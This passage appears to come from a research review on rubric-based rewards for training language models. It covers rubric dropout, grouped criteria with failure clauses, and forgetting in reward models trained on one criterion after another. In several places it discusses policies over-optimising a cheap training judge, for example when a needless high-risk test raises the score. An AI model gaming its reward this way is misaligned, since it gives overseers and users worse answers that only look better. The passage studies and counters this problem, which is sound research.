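Dropout helped in almost every case, and most in science, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model ended 21.5 points below its peak without dropout and 16.4 points below with half the criteria removed. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Finding that peak requires regular checks by a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

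Dropout also doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric or increase the weight of those that have little. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, it leaves the direction of the reward unchanged and only adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics to keep some criteria from being outweighed by others. A language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In an emergency consultation, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains.

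Suppose six equally weighted criteria are split into two groups of three, and an answer meets all of them except a clear emergency referral. It scores 5/6, or 0.83, under a weighted sum but only 0.5 with grouping, because missing one criterion fails the whole group. Grouping therefore limits how far the other criteria can make up for the missing referral, but doesn't fully prevent it, since the answer still gets credit for the other group.

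Before training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked how the rewards respond to edits. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered the new reward by 5.8. Deleting the key advice lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points and the new reward by 2.2.

After training on medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and its coverage rose from 32.1 to 35.0. With 8 billion parameters, appropriateness was 45.8 instead of 29.5. The smaller policy's appropriateness score was still well below the 54.1 it had before training. Asking the judge for one score for the whole list is much simpler and gave almost identical results for the smaller policy.

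Rewarding a response only when it meets every criterion can also leave the policy with too little to learn from. Suppose there are four equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently. If it meets each of the other three half the time, improving on the fourth raises its expected reward half as much as it would under a weighted sum. If it meets each of them a fifth of the time, the same improvement raises the reward only about 3% as much. A policy that starts out weak may therefore learn faster with partial credit, as some of Shang and colleagues' experiments found.

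### What happens after a later stage on one criterion?

Only the experiments on jointly trained reward models, with and without hybrid sampling, added narrow training afterward and measured what was lost. The other results in this section don't come from evaluators that learned one criterion and then another, so the last column of the table gives predictions for those designs, based on how they work.

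| Design | Link that the evidence tests | What a later stage on one criterion could change |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Evaluator | Every criterion; typical losses of 4 to 9 points, depending on the dataset |
| Joint training with hybrid sampling | Evaluator | Every criterion; a typical loss of about 3 points on Hummer |
| ArmoRM | Evaluator | Only the new output and the gating weights, if the network stays frozen |
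| ODIN; comparisons and ratings together | All except the effect of narrow training | Every output, through the shared network |
| Llama 2's separate models | Evaluator | Only the model in training |
| Constrained RLHF and GDPO | Policy and quality | The policy, but no evaluator |
| Crome | Evaluator, and quality through best-of-n sampling | Old criteria mainly by outweighing them, if the new pairs match on them |
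| Rubric Dropout and protocol-level rubrics | Policy and quality | The policy, but not the judge |

Freezing the old parts or keeping the evaluators separate should protect best against forgetting, because later training doesn't change the old weights. Both require a developer to know the criteria in advance and choose how to combine them. For a single reward model that has to keep learning, reusing old preference data has better support from sequential experiments, though mostly from the robotics study.
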